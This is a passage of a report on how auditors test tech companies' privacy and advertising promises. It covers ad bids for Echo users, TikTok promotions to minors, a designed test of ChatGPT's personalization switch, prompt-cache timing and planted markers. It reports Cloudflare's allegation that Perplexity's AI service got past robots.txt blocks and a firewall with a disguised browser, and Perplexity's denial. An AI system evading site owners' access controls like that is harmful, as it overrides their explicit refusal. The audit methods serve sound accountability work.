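The researchers already called the Gmail results obsolete when they published them in 2015, and in 2017 Google announced that it would stop using the contents of consumer Gmail to personalize ads. That promise would be easier to test because an auditor would not need to decide which emails are sensitive. But experiments like these cannot reveal everything. In 2014, court documents indicated that Google could have used emails in its ad-free accounts for schools to target ads in people's personal accounts, and Google agreed to disable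 the feature.

The AdFisher experiments, also from 2014, tested Google's settings page, where people could see and edit the interests and traits used to choose their ads. Editing the page changed the ads, but visiting substance-abuse websites also changed them without changing the page. So the page left out some of what influenced the ads, even if the cause was only remarketing. The difference in job ads between male and female accounts raised a question of discrimination, but it broke no promise about data, because the page openly included gender as a setting.

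Auditors can now sometimes read how an ad was targeted instead of inferring it. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, bans using especially sensitive data to profile people for ad targeting. The social network X publishes a repository of ads that includes the keywords advertisers used to select their audience. AI Forensics' *When Personal Becomes Profitable* (2025) used this repository and found major brands targeting people by political opinion, sexual orientation, religious belief and health. The energy company TotalEnergies, for example, had excluded people interested in Green politicians. These keywords are more direct evidence than a correlation between emails and ads, but auditors can get them only if a platform publishes them.

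### What advertisers bid for Amazon Echo users

An auction decides which ad a person sees, and the bids can reveal more than the ad does about what advertisers know about that person. Many websites use header bidding, in which the visitor's browser collects advertisers' bids, so an auditor can read them, including the losing ones. Advertisers tend to pay more for a visitor they know something about, so higher bids can be a sign that they have received data about the visitor.

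Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2023), in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, studied Amazon's Echo, a speaker that people control by talking to its assistant, Alexa. Amazon's privacy policy said that the company collected data when people talked to Alexa. The researchers found no statement in the policy, or in Amazon's pages about Alexa, that Amazon would use this data to choose ads.

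The researchers created nine personas, each with its own Amazon account, Echo and internet address. For each persona, they installed the 50 most-reviewed voice apps, which Amazon calls skills, from one category, such as fashion or pets. A computer-generated voice then spoke sample commands to each skill. A tenth account, the control, had an Echo but no skills, and nobody spoke to it.

The researchers then opened a browser logged in to each persona's Amazon account and visited 200 websites that used header bidding. They did this six times after installing the skills and 25 times after speaking to them. All the personas visited the same sites at the same time, and the researchers compared bids only for ad spaces that loaded for every persona.

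Installing the skills made no clear difference. The bids below were made after the conversations and are prices for a thousand views of an ad. The p-values compare each persona with the control and are corrected for testing nine personas.

| Persona | Median bid | Mean bid | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation and trip planners | 0.099 | 0.255 | 0.015 |
| Connected car | 0.099 | 0.267 | 0.026 |
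| Dating | 0.099 | 0.198 | 0.030 |
| Pets and animals | 0.156 | 0.223 | 0.030 |
| Religion and spirituality | 0.120 | 0.323 | 0.030 |
| Fashion and style | 0.090 | 0.403 | 0.040 |
| Smart home | 0.071 | 0.218 | 0.225 |
| Wine and beverages | 0.065 | 0.313 | 0.225 |
| Health and fitness | 0.057 | 0.310 | 0.225 |
| Control | 0.030 | 0.153 | |

The best-known number from this study is that advertisers bid up to 30 times more for some personas. That figure compares the highest bids for the health and fitness persona with the average bid for the control. A few very high bids can produce such a ratio even if most bids are similar, and the difference between this persona and the control was not statistically significant. The medians in the table, which are roughly two to five times the control's, are a better guide to typical bids.

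The p-values also overstate the evidence. The researchers tested individual bids, but there was only one account per persona, and bids for the same account are not independent. The control had the lowest median and the lowest mean, but if the conversations had no effect, each of the ten accounts would have a one in ten chance of ranking lowest on a given measure. Chance is a less likely explanation because there was no clear difference before the conversations, but several accounts per persona would have settled whether it was responsible. And because nobody spoke to the control's Echo, the bids cannot show whether advertisers responded to what people said or only to their being active users.

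Better evidence came from Amazon's own records. Privacy law lets people request the data a company holds about them, and the researchers did so for every persona. After the conversations, Amazon's files listed "Fashion" and "Beauty & Personal Care" among the fashion persona's advertising interests, and "Home & Kitchen" among the smart home persona's. Interpreting these labels requires no statistical test, but Amazon returned interests for only three of the nine personas, and some were odd, such as the interest in pet supplies listed at one point for the smart home persona.

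The ads themselves added little evidence. The researchers collected 20,210 ads and examined 334 from Amazon and the makers of the skills. Only the health and fitness persona saw an Amazon ad for a dehumidifier, which fits an air-quality skill it had used. But only the religion persona saw ads for Amazon's Kindle and Wi-Fi routers, which fit none of the skills it had used, so an ad shown to only one persona is weak evidence of targeting.

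The researchers also looked for signs that Amazon had shared Echo data with other companies. They found 41 companies that matched their tracking cookies with Amazon's, and for six of the nine personas these partners bid more on average than other advertisers. But the higher bids are poor evidence of sharing, because the partners also bid about three times as much as others, on average, for the control, which had no Echo conversations to share.

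After the researchers released a first version of the paper, Amazon changed its Alexa pages to say that it uses interactions with Alexa to target ads. The audit had revealed this use, which Amazon had not previously disclosed. Amazon had not promised to avoid using the data, and nothing in the study suggests that it stopped.

### Reading profiles and testing opt-outs

Iqbal and colleagues had studied skills, most of which come from other companies. In *Echoes of Privacy*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues (2024) tested whether the assistants themselves build profiles of their users. Over 20 months, they ran 1,171 experiments with 24,530 queries on Google Assistant, Alexa and Apple's Siri. They trained each new account with questions that suited a persona, such as questions about luxury goods for a wealthy person. Then they requested the account's data and looked for labels such as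 "high income".

Google and Amazon both assigned labels, often only after several days. Google's labels could be wrong or inconsistent, and the same questions sometimes led to different labels at different times. Google also labeled some accounts that had never asked anything. An auditor who looked only at trained accounts could have mistaken these labels for the result of a conversation, so the 200 untrained accounts the researchers also created were important for showing which labels appeared without training.

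The researchers found no labels for Siri. That result relies on Apple's own answer to a data request, and such answers can be incomplete, as Facebook's download had omitted a phone number that advertisers could use. For Google and Amazon, the study confirmed a practice that their privacy policies already acknowledged, so it did not show that either company had broken a promise or hidden how it used data.

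An opt-out is a firmer commitment than a general privacy policy, and advertisers' bids can also help test whether it is honored. For *Opted Out, Yet Tracked*, Zengrui Liu, Umar Iqbal and Nitesh Saxena simulated users who refused the use of their data under European and Californian privacy law, then examined what advertisers bid to show them ads. In many cases, the bids suggested that advertisers were still using the data. If so, this is more serious than anything in the Echo study, because the users had exercised a legal right to refuse. But a high bid does not show whether the website failed to pass on the refusal or an advertiser received it and ignored it.

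### Ads for minors on TikTok

Article 28(2) of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids platforms to show ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Profiling means automatically using personal data to assess or predict things about a person, such as their interests. The act counts something as an advertisement only if the platform receives payment for promoting it. If a cosmetics company pays an influencer to praise a lipstick but pays TikTok nothing, the video does not count.

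Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, tested TikTok's compliance in December 2025. They created four pairs of accounts, with the two accounts in each pair sharing an interest and a gender. Based on their stated birth dates, one account holder in each pair was 16 or 17 and the other was 20 or 21. All the accounts connected through IP addresses in Germany. For a day, each account searched for its topic and watched, liked and saved matching videos. Then it spent an hour a day for ten days on TikTok's main feed, engaging with videos on its topic and skipping the rest. The researchers dropped the politics pair because their software classified its videos poorly, which left six accounts and 7,095 videos.

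A vision-language model sorted the videos into formal ads, which TikTok had been paid to show, and other commercial content, whether or not its creator had labeled it as commercial. Two of the researchers checked 113 videos and agreed with the model on the type of about nine in ten.

| Account | Formal ads | On its topic | Other commercial videos | On its topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, beauty | 21 | 1 | 148 | 136 |
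| Minor, fitness | 0 | 0 | 45 | 40 |
| Minor, gaming | 7 | 3 | 44 | 41 |
| Adult, beauty | 6 | 2 | 240 | 154 |
| Adult, fitness | 301 | 58 | 233 | 214 |
| Adult, gaming | 208 | 49 | 93 | 82 |

The researchers measured profiling by taking the share of an account's ads on its topic and subtracting the share on that topic among the other accounts in the same age group. For the minor interested in beauty, 92% of commercial videos other than formal ads were about beauty, compared with 6% for the other two minors, a difference of 86 percentage points. The three minors' differences ranged from 84 to 93 points. The adults' differences for formal ads were only 10 to 16 points.

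Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with Article 28(2) for formal ads, but that minors still receive commercial content chosen to suit their interests. The evidence for compliance is thin. The minors saw only 28 formal ads, four of which were on their topic, compared with 21% of the adults' formal ads. If TikTok had profiled the minors as much as the adults, four or fewer matches out of 28 would occur about a quarter of the time, even if every ad were independent. The gaming result even suggests that profiling did occur, since three of that minor's seven formal ads were about gaming. The difference was significant in the researchers' test, although they rightly considered the numbers too small to rely on. An exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.08.

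The evidence is clearer that TikTok showed minors fewer formal ads, which made up about 1% of the videos shown to minors' accounts and 11% of those shown to adults' accounts. But the minor's account interested in beauty was shown more formal ads than the matching adult's account. There was only one account for each combination of age and interest, so we can't tell whether this exception applies to beauty in general or only to those two accounts.

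The finding about other commercial content is much stronger because the difference is so large. It is hard to imagine an accident that would fill one account with beauty promotions and another with gaming promotions, each matching what the account had liked. The tiny p-values are less persuasive because they again treat each ad as independent. There are only six ways to match three minors with three interests, so a permutation test on whole accounts could not give a p-value below 1/6. Including the adults makes 36 combinations and lowers the minimum to about 0.03. Six accounts are enough to show that promotions were matched to interests, but not to say how strong the effect is for teenagers in general, who have several interests and much longer histories on TikTok.

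The difference may not mean that TikTok singles out promotions for targeting. These accounts had taught TikTok to show them videos on one topic, and a feed full of beauty videos will contain many beauty promotions even if the software ignores whether a video is commercial. An auditor could test whether TikTok treats promotions differently by checking whether they match the user's interests more closely than ordinary videos do. The effect on a 16-year-old may be much the same either way, and Solarova and colleagues want the EU to define advertising by its commercial purpose and extend the ban on profiling minors to match. Under the present definition, most of the targeted promotion they recorded is legal.

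## Do chatbots draw on conversations they are told to ignore?

OpenAI has made a more precise promise about advertising than most of the companies in the older audits. OpenAI says that if a ChatGPT user turns off ad personalization, it will choose ads using the current chat and ignore the user's other chats. An auditor can test a rule this specific, but the main audits of ChatGPT's ads have measured other things. To test it, an auditor could borrow methods from studies of other AI services.

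### OpenAI's rules for ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults on its Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matched ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and interactions with ads. By 31 August it was selling ads in more than 40 countries. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) said the system might look beyond the current conversation "depending on the country and a user's settings".

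The rules below come from OpenAI's help page on ads as it stood in late October 2026.

| Information | Personalization on | Personalization off |
|---|---|---|
| The current chat | Used | Used |
| General location and language | Used | Used |
| Other chats and memory | Used if the user allows it | Not used |
| Ads the user has seen, hidden or clicked | Used | Not used |
| Topics OpenAI has linked to the user | Used | Not used |

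A second switch covers only past chats and memory, so a user can keep personalized ads but exclude earlier conversations from them. Personalized ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. That may explain why *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on 31 August that ChatGPT did not yet use earlier chats for ads and would ask users before it started. An auditor should record the country and date of every test, because the same ad could break OpenAI's rules in one place but not in another.

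OpenAI says advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views or clicks, and never a user's chats, memories, name, email address or precise location. In May 2026 it gave advertisers better tools for measuring their campaigns, and *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) repeated that OpenAI would not share conversations or personal details with them. This promise covers only sharing, so OpenAI could keep it and still use old chats to pick ads for someone who had told it not to.

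OpenAI also says it does not place ads near sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics. In *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, Deda (2026) reported how often ads appeared when SE Ranking, Deda's company, sent ChatGPT 50,006 commercial prompts on 23 July 2026. SE Ranking sells tools for tracking such ads. Ads appeared on 28.69% of the healthcare prompts and 28.76% of those about news and politics. These figures alone don't show that OpenAI broke its rule, because many prompts in the news category were about newspaper subscriptions, and someone can shop for a healthcare product without revealing anything about their own health. An auditor would have to find ads beside prompts that were plainly personal or political.

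### Who sees ads, and how advertisers reach them

In August 2026, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, an audit that used 91 sock-puppet accounts. They used neighborhood characteristics to design accounts representing users of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers ran more than 127,000 conversations using 335 prompts and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or about one ad for every 35 conversations.

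Accounts representing lower-income users were more likely to see ads. For every additional $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing one were multiplied by 0.98. Over a difference of $50,000, this compounds to 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, so the odds for the richer account would be little more than a third of those for the poorer one. This result is sensitive to rounding, since a true figure of 0.975 or 0.985 would give 0.28 or 0.47. The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but cautioned that their sample was too small to settle that question.

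It is unclear why income made a difference. Advertisers may have chosen their audiences in a way that favored poorer areas, or the accounts' conversations may have differed. OpenAI also openly uses general location, which is permitted and correlates with income. The study covered 127,000 conversations, but income varied between accounts, and there were only 91 accounts.

Lurie and colleagues compared accounts that represented different kinds of people and measured whether ads appeared, so their audit does not test the promise about personalization. ChatGPT could show poorer users twice as many ads while ignoring all their earlier conversations, or show everyone the same number while using old chats to choose every ad. To test the promise, an auditor must compare accounts that differ only in their earlier chats, with personalization off, and measure what the ads are about.

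Cox (2026), in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts, Phone Number*, describes how the news site 404 Media bought two ads in ChatGPT, both telling users that OpenAI hires people to read their chats. OpenAI lets advertisers provide "context hints", which describe the conversations in which they want an ad to appear. The hints guide the matching but are not strict rules. 404 Media asked for people discussing privacy, ChatGPT's own privacy, or current technology.

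An advertiser can learn something about a user from this arrangement even if OpenAI shares no conversations. If someone clicked on 404 Media's ad, 404 Media could guess that they had been asking ChatGPT about privacy or technology. If the hint were about divorce or debt, the guess would be more intrusive, though it would often be wrong because the matching is loose.

Cox also found that advertisers can upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT users. A list must have more than 25,000 entries before an advertiser can target the people on it. OpenAI described a stricter requirement of 25,000 matched users and said that advertisers cannot see who matched or select particular people from the list, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026).

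The minimum makes it hard to repeat the experiment that exposed Facebook's use of security phone numbers, because an auditor is unlikely to run 25,000 accounts. But advertisers can use shorter lists to exclude people. An auditor could run an ad with a very broad context hint, put a random half of their own accounts on an exclusion list, and check whether the ad stopped appearing on those accounts. If the auditor had given OpenAI a phone number for each account only for security, this would test whether OpenAI matched such numbers to advertisers' lists.

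404 Media's test revealed which tools OpenAI offers advertisers. It did not involve users with different chat histories, so it also leaves the personalization promise untested. But it does show another way an auditor could be misled. A dog owner may see a dog food ad in an unrelated chat because a pet shop uploaded the owner's email address, not because ChatGPT used an earlier conversation about the dog. OpenAI mentions advertisers' "targeting selections" on its help page but does not explain whether turning off personalization removes a user from lists of uploaded addresses.

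### A test of the personalization switch

Suppose an auditor opens ChatGPT accounts in the United States and randomly assigns each one to one of three groups. The auditor gives each account a new email address that no advertiser has seen, and never clicks on an ad.

| Group | Earlier chat | Ad personalization during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Getting a dog | Off |
| Control | Renovating a kitchen | Off |
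| Comparison | Getting a dog | On |

The auditor first uses the treatment and comparison accounts to have long chats about dog breeds, dog beds and pet insurance, and the control accounts to have equally long chats about kitchen cabinets and tiles. The auditor then turns off personalization in the treatment and control groups, waits a day in case the setting takes time to work, and opens new chats in all three groups. In these chats, the auditor sends the same prompts from every account. The prompts are unrelated to dogs or kitchens but commercial enough to attract ads, such as requests for advice on choosing a suitcase or a printer. The outcome, fixed in advance, is whether at least one ad for dog products appears in an account.

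The auditor can't use ChatGPT's Temporary Chats for the new conversations, because OpenAI shows no ads in them. If ChatGPT's memory includes the dog, it might suggest a suitcase with room for a dog's blanket, and a dog ad could then follow from the current chat, which OpenAI may use. OpenAI's list of what it uses when personalization is on includes "personalized model responses" in the current chat, but the list doesn't specify whether OpenAI uses them when personalization is off. The auditor can best avoid this problem by turning off ChatGPT's memory in the treatment and control groups before the new chats begin. Another pair of groups with memory on could show whether old conversations affect the ads through ChatGPT's replies.

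The choice of control topic can bias the results, because OpenAI does not show ads to users it believes are under 18 and predicts age partly from the topics they discuss. If the control accounts chatted about history homework, OpenAI might classify more of them as teenagers and show them no ads. The treatment group would then see more dog ads simply because it saw more ads of every kind. Kitchens suggest an adult user about as strongly as pet insurance does, and the auditor can check that both groups see a similar number of ads overall.

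The number of accounts needed depends on how often dog ads appear by chance. About 26% of Deda's prompts brought up an ad, so an account that sends 20 such prompts would see about five ads. If about one ad in 260 is for dog products, roughly 2% of the control accounts will see at least one. If leftover information from the earlier chat makes such ads three times as common, about 6% of the treatment accounts will. The 2% and 6% rates are assumptions that a pilot study should check.

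Write *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two shares and *p̄* for their average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, counting differences in either direction, each group needs about

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

accounts. For 2% and 6%, this gives 376.

| Control accounts that see a dog ad | Treatment accounts that see one | Accounts needed per group |
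|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 3,826 |
| 2% | 6% | 376 |
| 2% | 10% | 138 |
| 10% | 14% | 1,035 |

The formula is approximate, and an exact permutation test would need about 425 accounts per group instead of 376. Either number is far more than the 91 accounts Lurie and colleagues used for their whole study. Fewer accounts are needed if each sends more prompts. With 60 prompts per account instead of 20, the shares rise to about 6% and 17%, and the same formula gives 136 accounts per group. The extra prompts will help less if dog ads come in clumps.

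Suppose that 22 of 376 treatment accounts see a dog ad, and 8 of 376 control accounts do. If the earlier chats made no difference, random assignment would put at least 22 of those 30 accounts in the treatment group about 0.7% of the time. Because the accounts have memory off, new email addresses and no clicks, the result would be hard to explain unless ChatGPT's ad system had used the earlier chats.

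If the treatment and control groups look alike, the auditor needs the comparison group to interpret the result. If many accounts in the comparison group see dog ads, then dog advertisers were active and old chats did influence ads when OpenAI was allowed to use them, so the switch appears to work. But if dog ads are equally rare in all three groups, the experiment provides almost no evidence about the switch, because it may be that no advertiser was paying to reach dog owners that week. Even a clear negative result doesn't rule out small effects, since a test with 376 accounts per group would usually miss an increase from 2% to 3%.

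ChatGPT also shows users an explanation of why they are seeing an ad and a list of topics it uses to choose ads. Testers could use these to decide what to test. If a topic from an old chat stayed on the list after the user switched personalization off, it would be worth investigating, but OpenAI might store a topic without using it. The topic's absence from the list would not prove much either, as the experiments with Google's ad settings page showed.

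### Ads that match nothing

When a user has turned off personalization, an ad unrelated to the current chat is only weak evidence that ChatGPT is drawing on an old one. In Deda's results, about one ad in seven (14.35%) was no closer in meaning to its prompt than ads paired with prompts at random. For example, when the researchers asked about subscribing to a newspaper, ChatGPT showed an ad for a Texas electricity company, and when they asked for dating apps, it showed one for a clothing retailer.

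To find such mismatches, they used software that turns texts into lists of numbers and scores how similar their meanings are. They counted an ad as off-topic only if its score fell in the range typical of random pairs. A manual check found more ads that passed this test but did not seem relevant, so the true share of off-topic ads may be higher. Deda suggests that the context hints may be too vague, or that ChatGPT may not have enough suitable conversations for every ad.

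The rate varied enormously with the subject:

| Subject of the prompt | Ads that were off-topic |
|---|---|
| Pets | 2.6% |
| Travel | 4% |
| Healthcare | 5% |
| Relationships | 51.1% |
| News and politics | 54.2% |

In a randomized test, off-topic ads do not cause false accusations by themselves, because they appear in the treatment and control groups alike. But they reduce the test's power to detect a real difference. Detecting a four-point difference takes 376 accounts per group when 2% of control accounts see a dog ad, but 1,035 when 10% do. An auditor should therefore choose neutral prompts on subjects where ads usually match the topic, such as travel, and avoid relationships and news.

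The choice of theme matters too. The comparison site BestMoney was the leading advertiser on pet prompts, but it also led on insurance and business prompts and accounted for at least 13.56% of all the ads Deda found. If an auditor counted every BestMoney ad as a pet ad, much of the control group would appear to be targeted as dog owners. Sorting ads by their text rather than by advertiser avoids this error. It is also risky to choose a theme that depends on one company. Hungryroot placed about 80% of the ads on food and drink prompts, so a test built around food might find nothing if Hungryroot paused its campaign.

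### Asking an assistant what it has learned

Most ads reveal nothing about the user, so an auditor can test more directly whether a chatbot draws on earlier activity by looking at its answers. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) did this with ten popular AI browser assistants, which are extensions that can read the pages a person visits, summarize them and answer questions.

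The researchers exposed each assistant to clues about five traits of an invented user: location, age, gender, wealth and interests. They then used some prompts to test whether it had inferred the traits, and others to test whether it tailored its answers to them. They gave both kinds of prompt in the context where the clues had appeared and outside it. The prompts given outside that context are the useful ones here, because an assistant has to carry information over to do well on them.

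In the experiments based on web searches, four assistants (ChatGPT for Google, Copilot, Monica and Sider) showed signs of profiling on all five traits, both inside and outside the original context. Harpa personalized its answers only within the same context, and Perplexity and TinaMind showed no strong signs of profiling or personalization. Vekaria and colleagues also examined the design of ten assistants. Eight seemed to keep conversations separate as the user moved between pages, and only two shared the prompt history. At least two of the four assistants that showed signs of profiling outside the original context were therefore among the eight that seemed to keep conversations separate. An auditor who checked only whether old prompts were passed along could have missed this profiling.

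This method does not require the assistant to report accurately on its own workings, unlike asking a chatbot about its training data, which is a poor test. The researchers know the right answer because they invented the user. An assistant can still be right by luck, since one that always guesses "male" will be right about half the time. One that names the right city probably got it from somewhere, but perhaps only from the browser's internet address. Researchers can address these problems by assigning the traits at random and checking whether the answers follow them.

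The study did not find these assistants ignoring an instruction to forget, but an auditor could adapt its method to test a chatbot's memory setting. In one chat on each account, the auditor would tell the chatbot that the user is vegetarian, for a random half of the accounts, or enjoys crosswords, for the other half. The auditor would then turn memory off, open a new chat and ask for a dinner recipe. If 5% of the crossword group's recipes and 50% of the vegetarian group's were meatless, about 20 accounts per group would be enough to detect the difference. This test would need far fewer accounts than one based on ads, because every account would get a recipe but few would see an ad on the chosen theme.

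Finding no sign that a chatbot uses a conversation would not rule out the conversation's use in advertising. OpenAI says its ads run on separate systems from the chat model, so either could use a conversation that the other does not.

### Response times

A faster reply can also reveal that a system has kept someone's text. A language model does a lot of calculation on a prompt before it writes the first word of its answer. Many companies save the results for a while, which is called prompt caching. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the company can reuse the saved results and the answer starts sooner. If all customers share one cache, a stranger could send a prompt, time the reply and learn whether somebody else had recently sent the same text.

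In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether API providers share caches between users. (An API is a service through which other companies' programs send prompts to a model.) The auditor sends a long prompt from one account, then a prompt with the same beginning from an unconnected account. The auditor repeats this many times and compares the response times for the second account's prompts with those for prompts that nobody has sent before. If the accounts do not share a cache, both sets of times should follow the same distribution. Gu and colleagues found caches shared between users at seven API providers, including OpenAI.

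This timing test needs only black-box access, and the auditor chooses the prompts. Network delays and busy servers make individual response times unreliable, but sending the two kinds of prompt in random order spreads those delays across both. The test can still miss real sharing, for instance if the second prompt goes to a server that has not saved the first.

Such caching would break a promise to keep customers' data entirely separate, but it might not break a promise to keep one customer's data from influencing another's answers. One customer's prompt changes how quickly another customer gets a reply, so the system has used the prompt if response time counts as an output. But the words of the second customer's answer need not change, and the model does not learn what the first customer wrote. A stranger gets a fast reply only by guessing the text exactly, from the beginning, which makes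 it hard to steal a private letter but easier to fill in one missing detail in a standard form.

### What network traffic leaves out

Watching network traffic is often easier than running any of these experiments. Bekos and colleagues could read the conversation titles that chatbot websites sent to trackers, so they needed no control group or p-value. Vekaria and colleagues found similar evidence when they studied browser assistants. One assistant, Merlin, collected what users typed into web forms, including a social security number entered on a US tax website. It also sent users' prompts to Google Analytics.

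But examining network traffic would not help test OpenAI's personalization switch, because a ChatGPT user's browser sends every message to OpenAI whether the switch is on or off, and OpenAI chooses the ads on its own servers.

Inspecting network traffic is better suited to testing promises about sharing data than promises about using it. OpenAI says it gives marketing partners identifiers such as cookie IDs, internet addresses and scrambled versions of email addresses or phone numbers to promote its own products on other sites, but does not give them conversations. An auditor could catch a user's browser sending a conversation to one of those partners, but not OpenAI's servers sending it directly.

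Vekaria and colleagues say that Merlin's transfers to Google Analytics could allow advertisers to follow users around the web, but they did not observe this happening. An auditor could find out more by combining a traffic study with the bidding method from the Amazon Echo audit. The auditor would choose a chatbot website known to send conversation titles to an advertising tracker, then ask about dental implants in a random half of the browsers and about kitchen tiles in the other half. All the browsers would then visit the same websites with header bidding. If dental advertisers bid more for the browsers used to ask about implants, the conversation titles probably influenced the bids.

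## Can a planted link or invented word show that private or blocked content was read?

A planted marker is a unique link, word or page that can reappear, or receive a visit, only if someone or something read the content holding it. Experiments on ads can need hundreds of accounts because a dog ad may also appear by chance. A random word almost never does. Suppose an auditor draws 12 letters at random and puts them in one private document. There are 26¹², or about 9.5 × 10¹⁶, possible strings. If a chatbot with no access to the document wrote a billion different ones, the chance that the auditor's string was among them would be

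10⁹ / 26¹² ≈ 10⁻⁸

A single appearance of the string is therefore enough to rule out coincidence. The random draw serves as a control group, because the auditor could just as easily have drawn another string, and a system without access would be no more likely to write this one than any of the others.

The calculation also assumes that the marker was in only one place. If the auditor emailed the document to a colleague, or searched for the string online to check that it was unique, the system could have got it from the email or the search. The disputes over the tests below are mostly about such routes and hardly at all about coincidence.

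### Monitored links in private chats

In *A Black-Box Privacy Analysis of Messaging Service Providers' Chat Message Processing*, Kirchner, Koch and colleagues (2024) planted links in 105 messaging services. In the apps and on the chat websites, they controlled both the sender and the receiver, which were on separate networks. They sent three links and a new email address. Each link led to a page on their own server with a new, hard-to-guess address. They then logged every visit to the pages for at least 30 days.

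| Type of service | Tested | Links visited |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile apps | 36 | 21 |
| Websites with a chat function | 41 | 20 |
| Customer-service chats on company websites | 28 | 4 |
| Total | 105 | 45 |

No mail arrived at the email addresses, so an auditor who had planted only those would have found nothing on any service.

A planted link can be visited without the company reading the message. Many chat apps fetch a linked page to show a preview of it. In WhatsApp and Signal, the sender's phone does this, so the preview doesn't give the company's servers access to the link. Kirchner and colleagues identified these visits by comparing the visitors' IP addresses with those of their own devices. On nine of the 45 services where links were opened, only their devices had opened them. On the other 36, or 34% of all the services tested, a server had opened a link.

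Previews may also explain many of those visits, since 39 services displayed them. Some companies may also check links for malware or scams. To test for this, the researchers sent a link to a page of harmless files that antivirus programs wrongly flag, and another link that appears on lists of phishing sites. Among the chat websites, only Twitter blocked the phishing link, and no app blocked the page with the flagged files. This is weak evidence against scanning, because a good scanner would recognize that the files were harmless, and the phishing page no longer existed.

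The number and timing of visits are more informative. One link sent through LinkedIn drew nearly 80 requests in four minutes, including visits to pages it linked to, which is far more than a preview needs. Previews and security checks are useful only around the time a message arrives, but the app Bigo opened a link for the first and only time eight hours after the chat. For the gaming platform Steam, visits resumed after four days and continued for a month. Somebody must have stored those links, though the late visits don't show why.

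A visit to a planted link may not reveal who read the private content. The late visitors to the links sent through Steam identified themselves as Expanse, a company that scans the internet to find its customers' systems. Kirchner and colleagues think Steam may have shared the links, because only pages sent through Steam received these visits. But each marker was part of the page's domain name, and computers look up domain names through servers where other companies may record the lookups. Steam's first visit could therefore have exposed the name without Steam sharing it. An auditor can reduce this risk by putting the marker after the domain name, in the part of the address that encryption hides from the network.

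Software that opens a link can also give a misleading name. Signal's preview software identifies itself as "WhatsApp/2", so an auditor who trusted the label might accuse WhatsApp of reading Signal messages. IP addresses are harder to fake. Links sent to two companies that use the chat provider Drift received visits from the same five addresses, which suggests that Drift itself opened them. In customer-service chats, an employee could also have clicked the link, although the researchers asked staff not to.

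### Google's invented searches in Bing

Google used invented words to test Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Its engineers made up about 100 search terms that nobody would normally type, such as "hiybbprqag", and made Google show an unrelated web page as the top result for each one. From December 2010, twenty engineers searched Google for these terms on laptops with Internet Explorer and the Bing toolbar, and clicked on the planted results. Within a few weeks, Bing was returning some of the planted pages for the same terms. The marker was the pairing of a word with a page that did not contain it, so Bing could not have made the match by reading the page.

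When Google published the test in February 2011, Microsoft denied copying Google's results and accused Google of rigging the experiment. It said that Bing learned from the clicks of customers who had agreed to share their data, and that this was one of more than 1,000 signals it used. Both companies' accounts are consistent with the engineers' browsers sending Microsoft their searches and clicks. The test showed that Bing used this information, but not that it read Google's pages directly. It also didn't show how much the clicks mattered for ordinary searches, because Bing had almost no other information about a word like "hiybbprqag".

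Only about seven to nine of the 100 terms worked. If each marker has an 8% chance of reappearing, a test with one marker will usually miss real use, and an auditor needs about 36 markers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one reappear.

### Perplexity and the blocked websites

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away, but the file does not block them. The AI search service Perplexity has said that it follows such requests. In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, reported that it had tested this promise. It bought new domains that no search engine had indexed and asked Perplexity about them. Perplexity described what was on the pages.

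Cloudflare had barred all automated access in robots.txt and had set up a firewall against the crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) that Perplexity publicly identifies. According to Cloudflare, Perplexity then switched to a browser that looked like ordinary Chrome on a Mac.

For comparison, Cloudflare also tested ChatGPT, which stopped after reading robots.txt, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare accuses Perplexity of secretly crawling sites despite explicit blocks*. When Cloudflare blocked the disguised visitor as well, Perplexity gave only vague answers. This makes it unlikely that Perplexity had been guessing the content from the domain names, because it could have guessed just as well after the block.

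Perplexity called the report a sales pitch, since Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers, and said this crawler was not its own. It later argued that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, another company's browser service, for Perplexity's. Such a mistake could greatly weaken Cloudflare's wider claim that the disguised crawler made millions of requests a day across tens of thousands of domains. It would have less effect on the test-domain findings, because content from those domains appeared in Perplexity's answers, whoever fetched it.

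Perplexity also said that its software fetches pages when a user asks about them, which it considers different from crawling the web in advance. Cloudflare's test is weaker against this defense, because its questions named the secret domains and may have prompted the visits. The results show that Perplexity could obtain a blocked page on request, but not that it would have collected the page without being asked, kept a copy or trained a model on it.

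### Reddit's test post

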